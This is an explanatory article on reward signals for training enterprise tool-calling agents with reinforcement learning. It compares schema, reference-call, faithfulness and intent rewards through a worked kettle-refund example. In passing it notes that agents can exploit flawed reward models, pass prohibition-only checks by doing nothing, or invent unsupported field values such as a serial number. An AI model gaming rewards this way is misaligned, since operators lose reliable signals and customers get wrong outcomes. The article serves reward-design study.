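# Reward signals for enterprise agents: tool calls, schemas, retrieved evidence and user intent

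## What an enterprise agent is rewarded for, and how training uses the score

An enterprise agent is a language model that a company connects to its own software. It calls functions in that software, searches the company's documents, and talks with customers or employees, and it must follow the company's rules throughout. Reinforcement learning improves the model by letting it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score therefore has to represent everything the company wants from the agent. Four kinds of score are common, based on: whether a function call is well formed, whether it is the right call, whether the retrieved documents support the answer, and whether the user got what they wanted.

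The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) shows the usual layout. A database holds the company's records, and the agent can read or change them only through functions. A written document sets out the company's rules. A second language model plays the user, following an instruction that the agent never sees, and this simulated user cannot see what passes between the agent and the functions. At the end, the state of the database and the agent's messages determine the score. (Researchers usually call the rule document a "policy", which is awkward, since reinforcement learning already uses that word for the model in training. "Company rules" avoids the clash.)

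Later environments are larger. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the support desk of an online seller of computer parts, with 23 functions and more than 2,500 records of 14 types. To decide on a refund, the agent may have to check the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the product. The software does not make these checks itself. As *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) points out, an operation can be technically callable but inappropriate under the company's rules.

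Some companies already train agents this way for live use. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that a model trained on the company's own data handles nearly all of the English chat and email conversations of its support agent, Fin, and that this amounts to almost two million resolved issues a week. According to VentureBeat, the training included reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes.

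### A broken kettle

A retailer's agent might have four functions. One searches the company's policy documents, and another looks up an order. The third, `issue_refund`, sends the customer's money back, and the fourth, `issue_store_credit`, adds the money to the customer's account with the shop. These last two take the same fields, `order_id`, `amount` and `reason`.

Order 4417 is for a kettle, priced at 89.00, which arrived broken. Under the rules, a customer who writes within 30 days about goods that arrived broken, as this one has, can choose a full refund or store credit. In the clear version of the task, the customer asks for a refund for the broken kettle on order 4417. In the vague version, the customer says only "can you sort it out?" Either payment would then follow the rules, but the message doesn't show which one the customer would prefer.

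### What prompting and imitation leave undone

The simplest way to get an agent to do this properly is to write better instructions, but small models often still get individual calls wrong. Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, built synthetic copies of Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's issue tracker and wiki, and gave a prompted model of 4 billion parameters some routine tasks. Its calls had roughly the right form, but it put wrong values in fields, left out required ones, or read a record and stopped before changing anything. Its average reward for creating a wiki page was 0.35 out of 1. Reinforcement learning on the same reward raised that to 1.00, but this is weak evidence that the model would do as well on new prompts, because each scenario had only 6 to 12 prompts and the model was tested on the same ones it was trained on.

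Corecraft, by contrast, includes a held-out test. After one pass through 1,000 training tasks, the model Mehta and colleagues trained passed 36.8% of 150 unseen tasks, up from 25.4%.

Larger models make subtler mistakes. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a finance task in which a 120-billion-parameter model had to send statements to clients with outstanding balances, following the company's standard policy on statements. The model read the invoices and searched the catalogue of functions for a policy, but it never opened the inbox, where a manager's message set a minimum balance. It assumed standard practice and sent two statements, one for a balance below the minimum. After reinforcement learning on other tasks in simulated companies, the model read the inbox first and sent only the correct statement.

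The request had already told the model to follow the rule, so the problem was not a missing instruction. One could add "read the inbox first" to the prompt, but in the next task the rule may be in a spreadsheet tab. After training, the share of tasks in which the model never opened the inbox or the chat fell from 74.3% to 41.2% across the 600 tasks of AutomationBench, the benchmark this case comes from, and the pass rate rose from 14.8% to 27.5%. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in the result, but another group made AutomationBench, and programs grade the tasks.

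The other alternative is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model to reproduce recorded examples of good behaviour. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) gives the main reason this is insufficient for agents. It argues that training has to score whole attempts rather than single turns, because a wrong early call may do visible harm only many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon can still sound fluent. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add that a model trained by imitation can pick up superficial features of the examples. Their imitation-trained model copied phrases such as "but wait" from recorded reasoning and then failed to reject an unsuitable tool. They report a 15% gain for reinforcement learning over imitation. Scale AI, which sells such training to companies, reports a wider gap in *Training the Next Generation of Enterprise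 Agents* (Jenks and Denton, 2025), with improvements on an internal benchmark of up to 31 points from reinforcement learning against 12 from imitation.

The most careful comparison favors imitation over reinforcement learning. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan (2026) trained six sizes of the same model family on three public collections of function calls. Imitation did best in 15 of 18 settings when the training and test examples came from the same collection. When they came from different collections, reinforcement learning did best in 29 of 54 settings, but by less than one point on average over imitation, and it used far more computation per example. The imitation runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Ordinary imitation, which changes every weight, did clearly worse (80.4% against 88.0% on one collection),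 so a weak baseline may account for some of the advantage that earlier papers found for reinforcement learning.

This result should temper the case for reinforcement learning, but it covers only part of an agent's work. Laskar and colleagues tested whether a model reproduces the recorded calls, which is what imitation trains it to do. They didn't execute the calls, so an early mistake couldn't cause problems later in the conversation. A company that has many correct examples of short, self-contained calls should probably start with imitation. Scoring whole attempts makes more sense where the outcome depends on a long series of choices, or where several different series would work equally well. NVIDIA's developer guide, *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, gives compatible advice, recommending imitation if the model rarely gets the format right and reinforcement learning if it sometimes succeeds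 but not reliably.

### Policy, rollout and reward

In reinforcement learning the model in training is the policy, a rule for choosing the next output given everything so far. Qian and colleagues write the history after k steps as

s_k = (r_1, T_1, o_1), (r_2, T_2, o_2), …, (r_k, T_k, o_k)

where r_i is the model's reasoning at step i, T_i the set of functions it calls, and o_i what comes back, whether from the functions or from the user. (Here r stands for reasoning; in the formulas further down it stands for reward.) The policy takes s_k and produces the next reasoning and the next calls. A rollout is one complete history of this kind. For the kettle it might run: customer's message, order lookup, search of the rules, refund, closing message. The reward is the number that the rollout earns, and training tries to raise it. Nobody has to show the policy a correct rollout, but somebody has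 to decide how the number comes about.

A reward is verifiable when a program produces the score by checking a rule, a reference answer or the state of a system, for instance whether order 4417 now shows a refund of 89.00. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, recommends verifiable rewards wherever a task allows them, because the same rollout always earns the same score, the check takes almost no compute, and developers can work out in advance which behaviour will score well. But no simple program can tell whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so developers use a model-based reward for that. Another model scores the rollout, either after training on human preferences or by judging it against written criteria. This model only approximates what people want, and training can lead the agent to exploit its errors.

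Developers combine scoring by programs with scoring by models. The training run in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) sends each sample to a checking program or a reward model, depending on the kind of task. Mehta and Chen used hidden software tests to score one of their five datasets and a judging model to score the other four. Models also score some requirements that are matters of fact. In Mehta and Chen's simulated companies, the judging model reads the final state of the mail, calendar and ticket systems and decides which requirements the agent has met, although a program could check many of them.

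### From reward to advantage

A reward of 0.4 means little by itself. It may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, deals with this by comparing several rollouts of the same task. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate what score to expect; GRPO uses the average of the group instead. The advantage of a rollout is

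A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy attempts the clear version of the kettle task four times, under a reward that gives partial credit.

| Rollout | Reward r | r − mean | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds 89.00 on order 4417 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| Refunds 8.90 on order 4417 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Issues store credit of 89.00 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| Looks up the order, then stops | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

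The mean is 2.0 / 4 = 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. They average 0.09, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.3. Dividing each difference by 0.3 gives the last column. The training step then makes the outputs of the first rollout more likely and those of the other three less likely. A limit restricts how far one step can move the policy.

Training makes the second and third rollouts less likely even though they earned some reward, because their rewards were below the group's average. In the form of GRPO that scores only finished attempts, every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage. The rollout that refunded 8.90 may have looked up the right order first, and that lookup is penalized along with the wrong refund. This error is corrected only over many groups, because good lookups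 appear more often in successful rollouts.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the advantage. The formula would also divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as Qian and colleagues do, or give it a minimum value, as *OR Else* (2026) does. Mehta and Chen drop such groups. NVIDIA advises waiting until the model sometimes succeeds because, under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that always fails produces no differences in reward for the method to compare.

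The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Under a pass-or-fail reward, one success among four rollouts has an advantage of 1.73, while two successes have 1.00 each. Tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes therefore get more weight per unit of reward. Some developers, including Mehta and Chen, consider this a bias and skip the division, in which case the advantages in the kettle group would be the figures in the third column. Others keep it because a rare success on a hard task may be exactly what the policy should learn from. Published advantages also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. If one divides the summed squares by three instead of four, as statisticians do for a sample, the advantage of the first rollout in the kettle group is 1.44.

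The formula takes one number per rollout. When that number is a sum of several scores, the group mean and standard deviation describe only the sum, which causes problems.

### Four signals, four comparisons

Developers treat the scores as separate training targets. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), which describes a small conversational model, lists one training environment for tool calling and another for the tool-call schema, along with environments for structured outputs and instruction following. The four reward signals differ mainly in what they compare the rollout with.

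| Signal | Question | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Schema compliance | Is the function call well formed? | The schema: the machine-readable description of the function's permitted fields, types and values |
| Tool-call correctness | Is it the right call? | A reference call recorded as correct, or the state of the company's records afterwards |
| Faithfulness | Do the retrieved documents support every claim in the answer? | The documents |
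| Intent alignment | Did the user get what they wanted? | The latent goal: what the user wants, including what the request leaves unsaid |

The third rollout in the kettle group passes some of these checks and fails others. The agent calls `issue_store_credit` with order 4417, the amount 89.00 and the reason "arrived broken", and tells the customer that the rules allow store credit for goods that arrive broken. The call has every field it needs, with values of the right type, so it passes on schema compliance. The answer is also faithful, because the rules do allow store credit. But the customer asked for a refund, so both the call and the result are wrong. The verdict on the same rollout may change in the vague version. If the customer mainly wants to order another kettle from the same shop, store credit may suit them well, and scoring against a reference call that names `issue_refund` would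 penalize a rollout that gave them what they wanted.

Evaluations of working agents often find that an attempt passes one check and fails another. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) ran sixteen systems through 555 simulated business tasks at Salesforce and applied several checks to each. In one conversation, the agent made the required calls in the required order and gave a satisfactory reply, but it submitted a $15.50 checkout twice. Only the check on the final records caught this, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems, 650 attempts passed the check on the reply but failed the task.

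The systems also sometimes obeyed the rules without completing the task. In the 165 tasks that prohibited some action or protected some record, they respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts and completed the whole task in 66.8%. An agent that does nothing would respect every prohibition, so it would get the full reward if the reward were based only on prohibitions.

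## Schema compliance: whether a function call is well formed

A schema reward scores only the form of the function calls an agent makes, and an agent that makes no calls never breaks a schema. The reward is popular because it is easy to compute. A program needs only the text of the call and the schema, not a reference answer, database or judging model.

Agents usually write their calls in JSON, a notation that pairs field names with values inside braces. The right refund for the kettle is

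`{"order_id": 4417, "amount": 89.00, "reason": "arrived broken"}`

The schema for `issue_refund` requires all three fields: a whole number, a number above zero and text. Suppose it also allows an optional text field, `serial_number`, and forbids any other field. The retailer uses the serial number when it claims money back from the manufacturer.

### Four checks called "format"

Papers use the term "format reward" for checks of very different strength. The weakest checks look only for the markers that separate the parts of an output, such as the model's reasoning and its function call, so an output can pass even if the text between the markers is nonsense. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) gives a reward of 1 if an output has exactly one block of reasoning and one block of code in the right order, and 0 otherwise. ToolRL's format reward is also of this type.

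A stricter check is whether the text parses as JSON, which it won't if a brace is missing or there is a stray comma. Validating the call against a schema is stricter still. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) divides this validation into three conditions for function calls: the function is one of those available, the field names match the schema and include every required field, and every value has the right type. Schemas can also restrict values to a range, a pattern or a list of allowed values.

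Business rules often depend on facts outside the call. For example, a refund must not exceed what the customer paid, and the customer must have written within 30 days. A program can check both rules, but it has to look up the order. Other rules concern the sequence of calls, such as a rule that an agent must look up an order before refunding it. A schema for a single call cannot detect that another required call is missing. In *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that uses programs to check whether agents follow the rules in company manuals, 58% of the failed checks failed because the agent never made a required call, and 20% because it made a forbidden one.

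Here are six attempts at the kettle refund. Order 4471 is for a toaster, which the same customer bought in the same week for the same price.

| Attempt | Markers | Parses | Fits schema | Business rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund, closing marker missing | Fail | – | – | – |
| Right refund, final brace missing | Pass | Fail | – | – |
| Amount written as the text "89.00" | Pass | Pass | Fail | – |
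| Amount of 890.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 89.00 on order 4471 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 89.00 on order 4417 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Developers can move some business rules into the schema. If the software writes a new schema for each conversation, it can list the customer's orders as the only permitted values of `order_id` and cap `amount` at the highest price among those orders. These limits would block the 890.00 refund but not the toaster refund.

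### Turning the checks into a reward

The simplest design gives a reward of 1 for a call that validates and 0 for anything else. Several groups use less strict versions. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 for text that parses but has missing fields or wrong types. It uses this only as an auxiliary reward and later drops it. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives partial credit for field names, based on the number of names the output shares with the expected set divided by the number that appear in either.

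The reason for softening the score is that, with a complicated schema, every rollout in a group may fail and score 0, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a validator that computes the share of output tokens that are correct. If the text doesn't parse, the validator splits it at the error and pads it with control characters to check the rest. A kettle call of 20 tokens, with 3 of them in a wrongly quoted amount, would score about 0.85 instead of 0. The training adds the advantage from this validator to an advantage from a learned reward model. The model being trained also writes comments inside the object to reason about each field as it goes, and the validator ignores these comments.

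Lu and colleagues collected 108,528 schema files from GitHub and a public schema store, and kept the 40,706 that were usable, which were nested 16.7 levels deep on average. Their test covers complicated schemas, special characters that need escaping, and rules that appear only in a field's description, such as "write this in base64". Training with a reward signal raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 28.5% correct to 72.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 36.5% to 79.7%. Imitation training raised their scores only to 56.5% and 60.6%. GPT-4o scored 61.1% without extra training.

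Giving the model room to reason about the structure in comments helped more than the finer validator's partial credit. In shorter runs on the smaller model, the all-or-nothing reward gave 31.2%, adding the finer validator gave 35.6%, and adding the comments instead gave 44.9%. The gains did not carry over evenly to function calls. On the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, the larger model did better after reinforcement learning than after imitation (70.1% against 52.7%), but the smaller one did worse (57.0% against 64.1%).

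If a function call is scored by its proportion of correct tokens, valid but unnecessary fields dilute any error and raise the score. A call that the software would reject can still receive a positive advantage if the other calls in its group score lower.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, took a different approach, for turning old manufacturing records into structured data. Their reward compares the output with a reference object:

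R = ½ × (matching fields / all field names in either object + shorter length / longer length)

A field matches only if its value is identical to the reference, but an object of the right length earns 0.5 even if every value is wrong. Text that doesn't parse earns 0. The program rounds the result to one decimal place. A separate reward of 0 or 1 covers the markers. Neither reward uses a schema validator, although the paper is about schema adherence.

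Training began with GRPO on 20,000 synthetic examples and continued with imitation on another 10,000. On a test of 6,500 records, the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model filled 62.4% of fields correctly on average, compared with 41.4% for the far larger DeepSeek R1 and 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the model after each stage separately, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed.

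At Apple, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, combined a reference object with real validation. Their models extract data from images such as menus, charts and screenshots. The reward is

R = −0.1 if the output is not valid JSON
R = α × (field accuracy)² otherwise

where field accuracy is the share of the reference fields that the output gets right, and α is 1.0 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it doesn't. Squaring gives more weight to the last few errors: going from 50% to 60% accuracy adds 0.11 to the reward, and going from 90% to 100% adds 0.19.

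Applied to the kettle, with exact matching of values and with length counted in fields, the designs score mistakes very differently.

| Call | All-or-nothing validation | Agarwal and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right refund | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Final brace missing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Amount written as text | 0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Right refund plus a forbidden field | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
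| Refund on order 4471 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Right refund plus an invented serial number | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

Under the formula from *Think Inside the JSON*, four different mistakes earn the same 0.8. The SO-Bench formula gives a higher score to the refund with a forbidden field than to the refund on the wrong order. This seems right, because the software would reject the forbidden field and the agent could try again, whereas the wrong refund would go through. All-or-nothing validation reverses this ranking. But the SO-Bench formula also gives the refund on the wrong order a higher score than the call with the amount written as text, which the software would harmlessly reject as well. Order numbers need exact matching. Feng and colleagues compare some numbers by relative error, and by that measure 4471 is within 2% of 4417.

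### When imitation does better

Feng and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the same 14,000 examples, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the share of outputs that fit their schema from 58.7% to 72.0%, and field accuracy from 45.6% to 47.1%. Imitation reached 81.3% and 54.9%. When they applied reinforcement learning after imitation on 50,000 other examples, it added less than one percentage point to either figure. They suggest that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from answers by much stronger models, here mainly GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

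This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, but the two groups had different examples to imitate. In Lu and colleagues' work, neither automatic generators nor prompted models produced valid objects for the complicated schemas at scale. Where a stronger model can write good examples, a developer should probably have the small model imitate them first. Reinforcement learning makes more sense for schemas where the available models can't write good examples. How well it works also depends on how training divides credit among the tokens. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) tested this on a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in several passes. An existing method raised the model's adherence to real GitHub schemas from 60.6% to 69.4%, and better credit assignment raised it to 81.1%.

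### How often models still break schemas

The largest models have little left to learn from a schema reward. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.9% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Even at 99.3%, if failures were independent, about 13% of tasks with 20 calls would include at least one invalid call, though an agent can often read the error message and try again.

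Smaller models follow schemas much less reliably, especially deeply nested ones. On SO-Bench, GPT-5's output fit the schema in 96.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 97.7%, but open models ranged from 89.3% for one with 38 billion parameters to 16.3% for one with 2 billion.

Whether a function call is valid also depends on the software around the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. After fixes to how vLLM formatted prompts, 318 of 1,325 function calls still failed validation. Some of these called functions that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's own service had no validation errors, because a component called the Enforcer blocks such calls while the model is writing them.

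### Blocking invalid tokens instead of penalising them

The Enforcer uses constrained decoding. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing from them. Constrained decoding works out from the schema which tokens could continue a valid call, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

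P_C(s) = P(s) / Z for each permitted token s, and 0 for every other token

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. Suppose that after `"amount":` the model gives 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to 89 and 0.1 to other numbers. The schema requires a number, so the quotation mark drops out. Z is 0.4, and the probability of 89 rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed output is valid for any schema the decoder fully supports, which no reward can do. In *RL-Struct*, Hu and Wu (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write recipes in JSON, with separate rewards for required fields, parsing and content. The trained model reached 89.7% structural accuracy, while the same base model reached 99.8% with Outlines, a constrained decoding tool. Hu and Wu argued for training because Outlines made generation up to six times slower.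 That argument is weaker now, because Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured a slowdown of at most 3.7% with a newer tool, XGrammar, which also prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds.

Chavan tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four of them produced valid outputs between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time without constraints, and all five reached 100% with constraints. Two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text wrote them as numbers under constraints, and the numbers were correct. But on a task that needed both a web search and an email, the smallest model wrote only the search, which the schema permitted. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

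### Does blocking tokens make answers worse?

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calls to a calendar. Every call was valid, whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or decoding was constrained, but constrained decoding reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes became a booking for 180.

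*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) instead attributes most of the accuracy loss to asking for a format rather than enforcing it. Across six open models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average and enforcing lowered it by 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model could reason in ordinary prose first and format the answer afterwards. Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

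Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits that answer and the prompt and prior reasoning stay the same. This is because the constrained probability of the answer is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values from each step, and no Z exceeds 1. In their experiments, constraints that also ruled out impossible values, such as a five-letter answer where the question required four, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

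If this is right, Ray's result needs another explanation. The model already wrote valid calls every time, so removing invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing. Perhaps the prompts differed, or the decoder forced a field order or spacing that the validator did not require. A decoder that did this would still be a practical problem, because developers use decoders without modifying them. Feng and colleagues found that all six OpenAI and Google models they tested were 1.7 to 5.1 points less accurate at filling in fields through the companies' structured-output services than with a prompt alone. For GPT-5, the service even produced fewer valid outputs (95.0% against 99.7%). The safest arrangement is to let the agent reason freely, constrain only the call itself, and measure whether calls are correct as well as valid.

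### What is left for training

Constrained decoding can make a schema reward useless in training. If the constraint is on during rollouts, every call earns the full schema reward, and these equal rewards cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. A developer who wants the model to learn the schema has to turn the constraint off for those rollouts.

There are still good reasons to train models to follow schemas. Some systems that run open models lack an equivalent of Moonshot's Enforcer. Constrained decoding also leaves some failures of very small models only partly fixed. *VAREX* (2026) found that models below 4 billion parameters sometimes copied the schema instead of filling it in, or left most fields empty. An object full of empty text fields can still be valid. Training also makes the constraint interfere less, because when a model already assigns nearly all its probability to permitted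 tokens, Z is close to 1 and the decoder hardly changes what it writes.

Training should teach a model to use the schema it is given, because a model can easily learn to repeat familiar function names instead. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed the available functions, in one setting by merging them. In that setting, the software rejected 66% of the calls from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, typically because the model used an original name. The same errors could occur if a company renames its functions after training, so the training data should vary function names and fields. The schema reward should also stay small, because rewards for correct format are easy to get and can outweigh the reward for a correct result.

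### Valid calls with wrong contents

Any reward based only on the schema gives the toaster refund the maximum score. To detect the error, the reward must use other information, such as the customer's message or the state of the records after the call.

An invented serial number is harder to notice. The agent has no serial number for the kettle, but the schema has a field for one, so it writes a plausible value. Singh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model's output passed every validator even though it described someone as an "American country music artist" and the source didn't support "American". Overall, GPT-5.4's output almost always fitted the schema, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. *Agent Seer* (2026), which generates test scenarios from tool specifications, found the same imbalance in function calls, where 223 records failed mainly because of wrong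 values, 31 because of wrong types and 11 because of wrong field names. Optional fields with ambiguous meanings caused particular trouble.

Some rewards encourage the agent to make up the serial number. If the expected set of names includes `serial_number`, a reward for matching names gives the agent three quarters of the full amount when it omits the field and the full amount when it invents a value. The SO-Bench formula neither rewards nor penalizes the invented field, because it counts only the fields in the reference, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add many unsupported fields without losing accuracy. The formula from *Think Inside the JSON* deducts for the extra field. The retailer could instruct the agent to omit the serial number unless the customer has supplied it, but a schema validator could not check whether the agent had complied.

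## Tool-call correctness judged against a reference call

A schema check passes the toaster refund because the schema holds no information about which order the customer meant. A reference call, which the training data record as correct, supplies that information. For the clear version of the kettle task, it is `issue_refund` with order 4417, the amount 89.00 and the reason "arrived broken". A program can compare the agent's call with it almost instantly, without a database or a judging model. It is harder to decide how much to reward a call that is partly right.

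### The ToolRL formula

Qian and colleagues built ToolRL's reward on partial credit. Their program makes three comparisons:

r_name = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

r_param = Σ |K_G ∩ K_P| / |K_G ∪ K_P|

r_value = Σ (number of fields whose value the agent's call reproduces exactly)

N_G and N_P are the sets of function names in the reference calls and in the agent's calls, so r_name is the number of names that the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. K_G and K_P are the field names of a reference call and of the agent's call paired with it. Both sums run over the reference calls. If there are several calls, the program picks the pairing that gives the highest total, R_max. A perfect answer would total

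S_max = 1 + number of reference calls + number of fields in them

and the reward rescales the total to run from −3 to 3:

R = 6 × R_max / S_max − 3

Training adds the format reward for markers, worth 0 or 1.

For the kettle, S_max is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. If the agent swaps two digits and refunds 98.00, it gets 1 point for the function name, 1 for the field names and 2 for the two correct values, so the reward is 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8. If it instead calls `issue_store_credit` with all three values correct, it gets 0 points for the function name, 1 for the field names and 3 for the values, so the reward is again 1.8. As it stands, the formula penalizes giving the customer the wrong kind of payment by the same amount as getting one value wrong.

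Published code behaves differently. Rhetee and yue-zeng-yue (2026), in *[algo] feat* added a version of this reward to verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. The code has switches that match ToolRL's experiments, so it is probably based on ToolRL's code. It compares fields only when the function name matches the reference, so `issue_store_credit` earns no points and scores −3.

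### The same calls under other rewards

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into the reward. Its gated reward gives 0.4 for the right function, 0.3 more if the field names match exactly, and another 0.3 if every value also matches. A wrong function scores 0 whatever its fields contain. The refund of 98.00 scores 0.7, and so would a refund with three wrong values, because there is no partial credit for values.

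Laskar and colleagues used a weighted reward:

R = max(0, 0.2 f + 0.3 n + 0.5 a − 0.1 e)

Here f is 1 if the output parses into calls; otherwise the whole reward is 0. The term n is the share of reference calls for which the agent called the same function. To compute a, the program averages the share of correct values over those matched calls, after taking a quarter off a call's share for each field that the reference lacks. The term e is the number of calls the agent makes beyond the number in the reference. The refund of 98.00 earns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. The store credit earns only the 0.2 for parsing.

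An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the agent's calls equal the reference calls and 0 otherwise. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers trained Tool-N1, a tool-calling model, with a reward of this kind that also required correctly formatted reasoning.

The following table leaves out the separate rewards for markers.

| Call | ToolRL formula | verl code | Gated | Weighted | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
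| Right refund | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Refund of 98.00 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Refund on the toaster's order, 4471 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Right refund, reason "broken on arrival" | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Right refund plus an invented serial number | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Right refund, made twice | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Store credit of 89.00 | 1.8 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

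Refunding the customer twice is a serious mistake, but only the all-or-nothing reward penalizes it as one. ToolRL's formula collects function names into a set, which drops repeats, so the second refund does not lower the reward. The verl code counts repeats and deducts 0.6. Liu and colleagues neither reward nor penalize extra calls. The weighted reward deducts 0.1, the same as for a harmless extra order lookup.

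The invented serial number now lowers the score under every reward. The gated reward even ranks that call below the one with the incorrect refund of 98.00, because the extra field breaks the match on field names and the call then loses credit for its values as well. The retailer would presumably prefer a correct refund with a made-up serial number to an incorrect one.

### Equal points, unequal harm

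Three rows of the table have identical scores in every column. The refund of 98.00 overpays the customer by 9.00. The refund on order 4471 pays the right amount but records it against the toaster, so the kettle still looks unrefunded and the customer could claim again. Giving the reason as "broken on arrival" does no harm. Each call has one wrong value out of three, and none of these rewards depends on which value is wrong or by how much, so a refund of 890.00 would score the same as one of 98.00.

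The penalty for an error also depends on the number of fields, which is irrelevant to how serious the error is. With three fields, each value is worth 1.2 of the 6 points on ToolRL's scale. If the retailer's function had ten fields, S_max would be 12 and a wrong amount would lower the reward by 0.5 points.

A developer who knows the business can improve on equal points with little effort. For refunds, the reward could be zero unless the function, order and amount are all correct, and the comparison could ignore the wording of the reason. Writing such rules takes some work for each function, which is probably why researchers who train on thousands of public functions use equal points. That work is more manageable for a company with four functions, or even forty.

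### Results on two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these rewards comes from two benchmarks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and API-Bank. These studies use the third version of BFCL, which includes single calls, parallel calls, multi-turn conversations, and requests that none of the available functions fits. API-Bank has 73 tools and tests whether a model can choose and use them in conversation, at three levels of difficulty.

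Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples. Half came from ToolACE, where the model sometimes has to reply without calling a tool. A quarter came from xLAM, whose examples often require several calls at once. The remaining quarter came from Hammer, which replaces function and field names with random ones so that the model has to rely on the descriptions. The researchers split longer conversations into single steps and put the recorded history in the prompt. The policy made four attempts at each step.

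The table gives overall accuracy in percent. The imitation models trained on the same number of examples.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | BFCL | 19.41 | 40.67 | 46.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | BFCL | 33.04 | 41.97 | 52.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BFCL | 41.97 | 36.53 | 58.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | BFCL | 22.09 | 44.16 | 44.10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | API-Bank | 30.65 | 47.07 | 63.15 |
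| Qwen2.5 3B | API-Bank | 51.59 | 50.92 | 67.00 |
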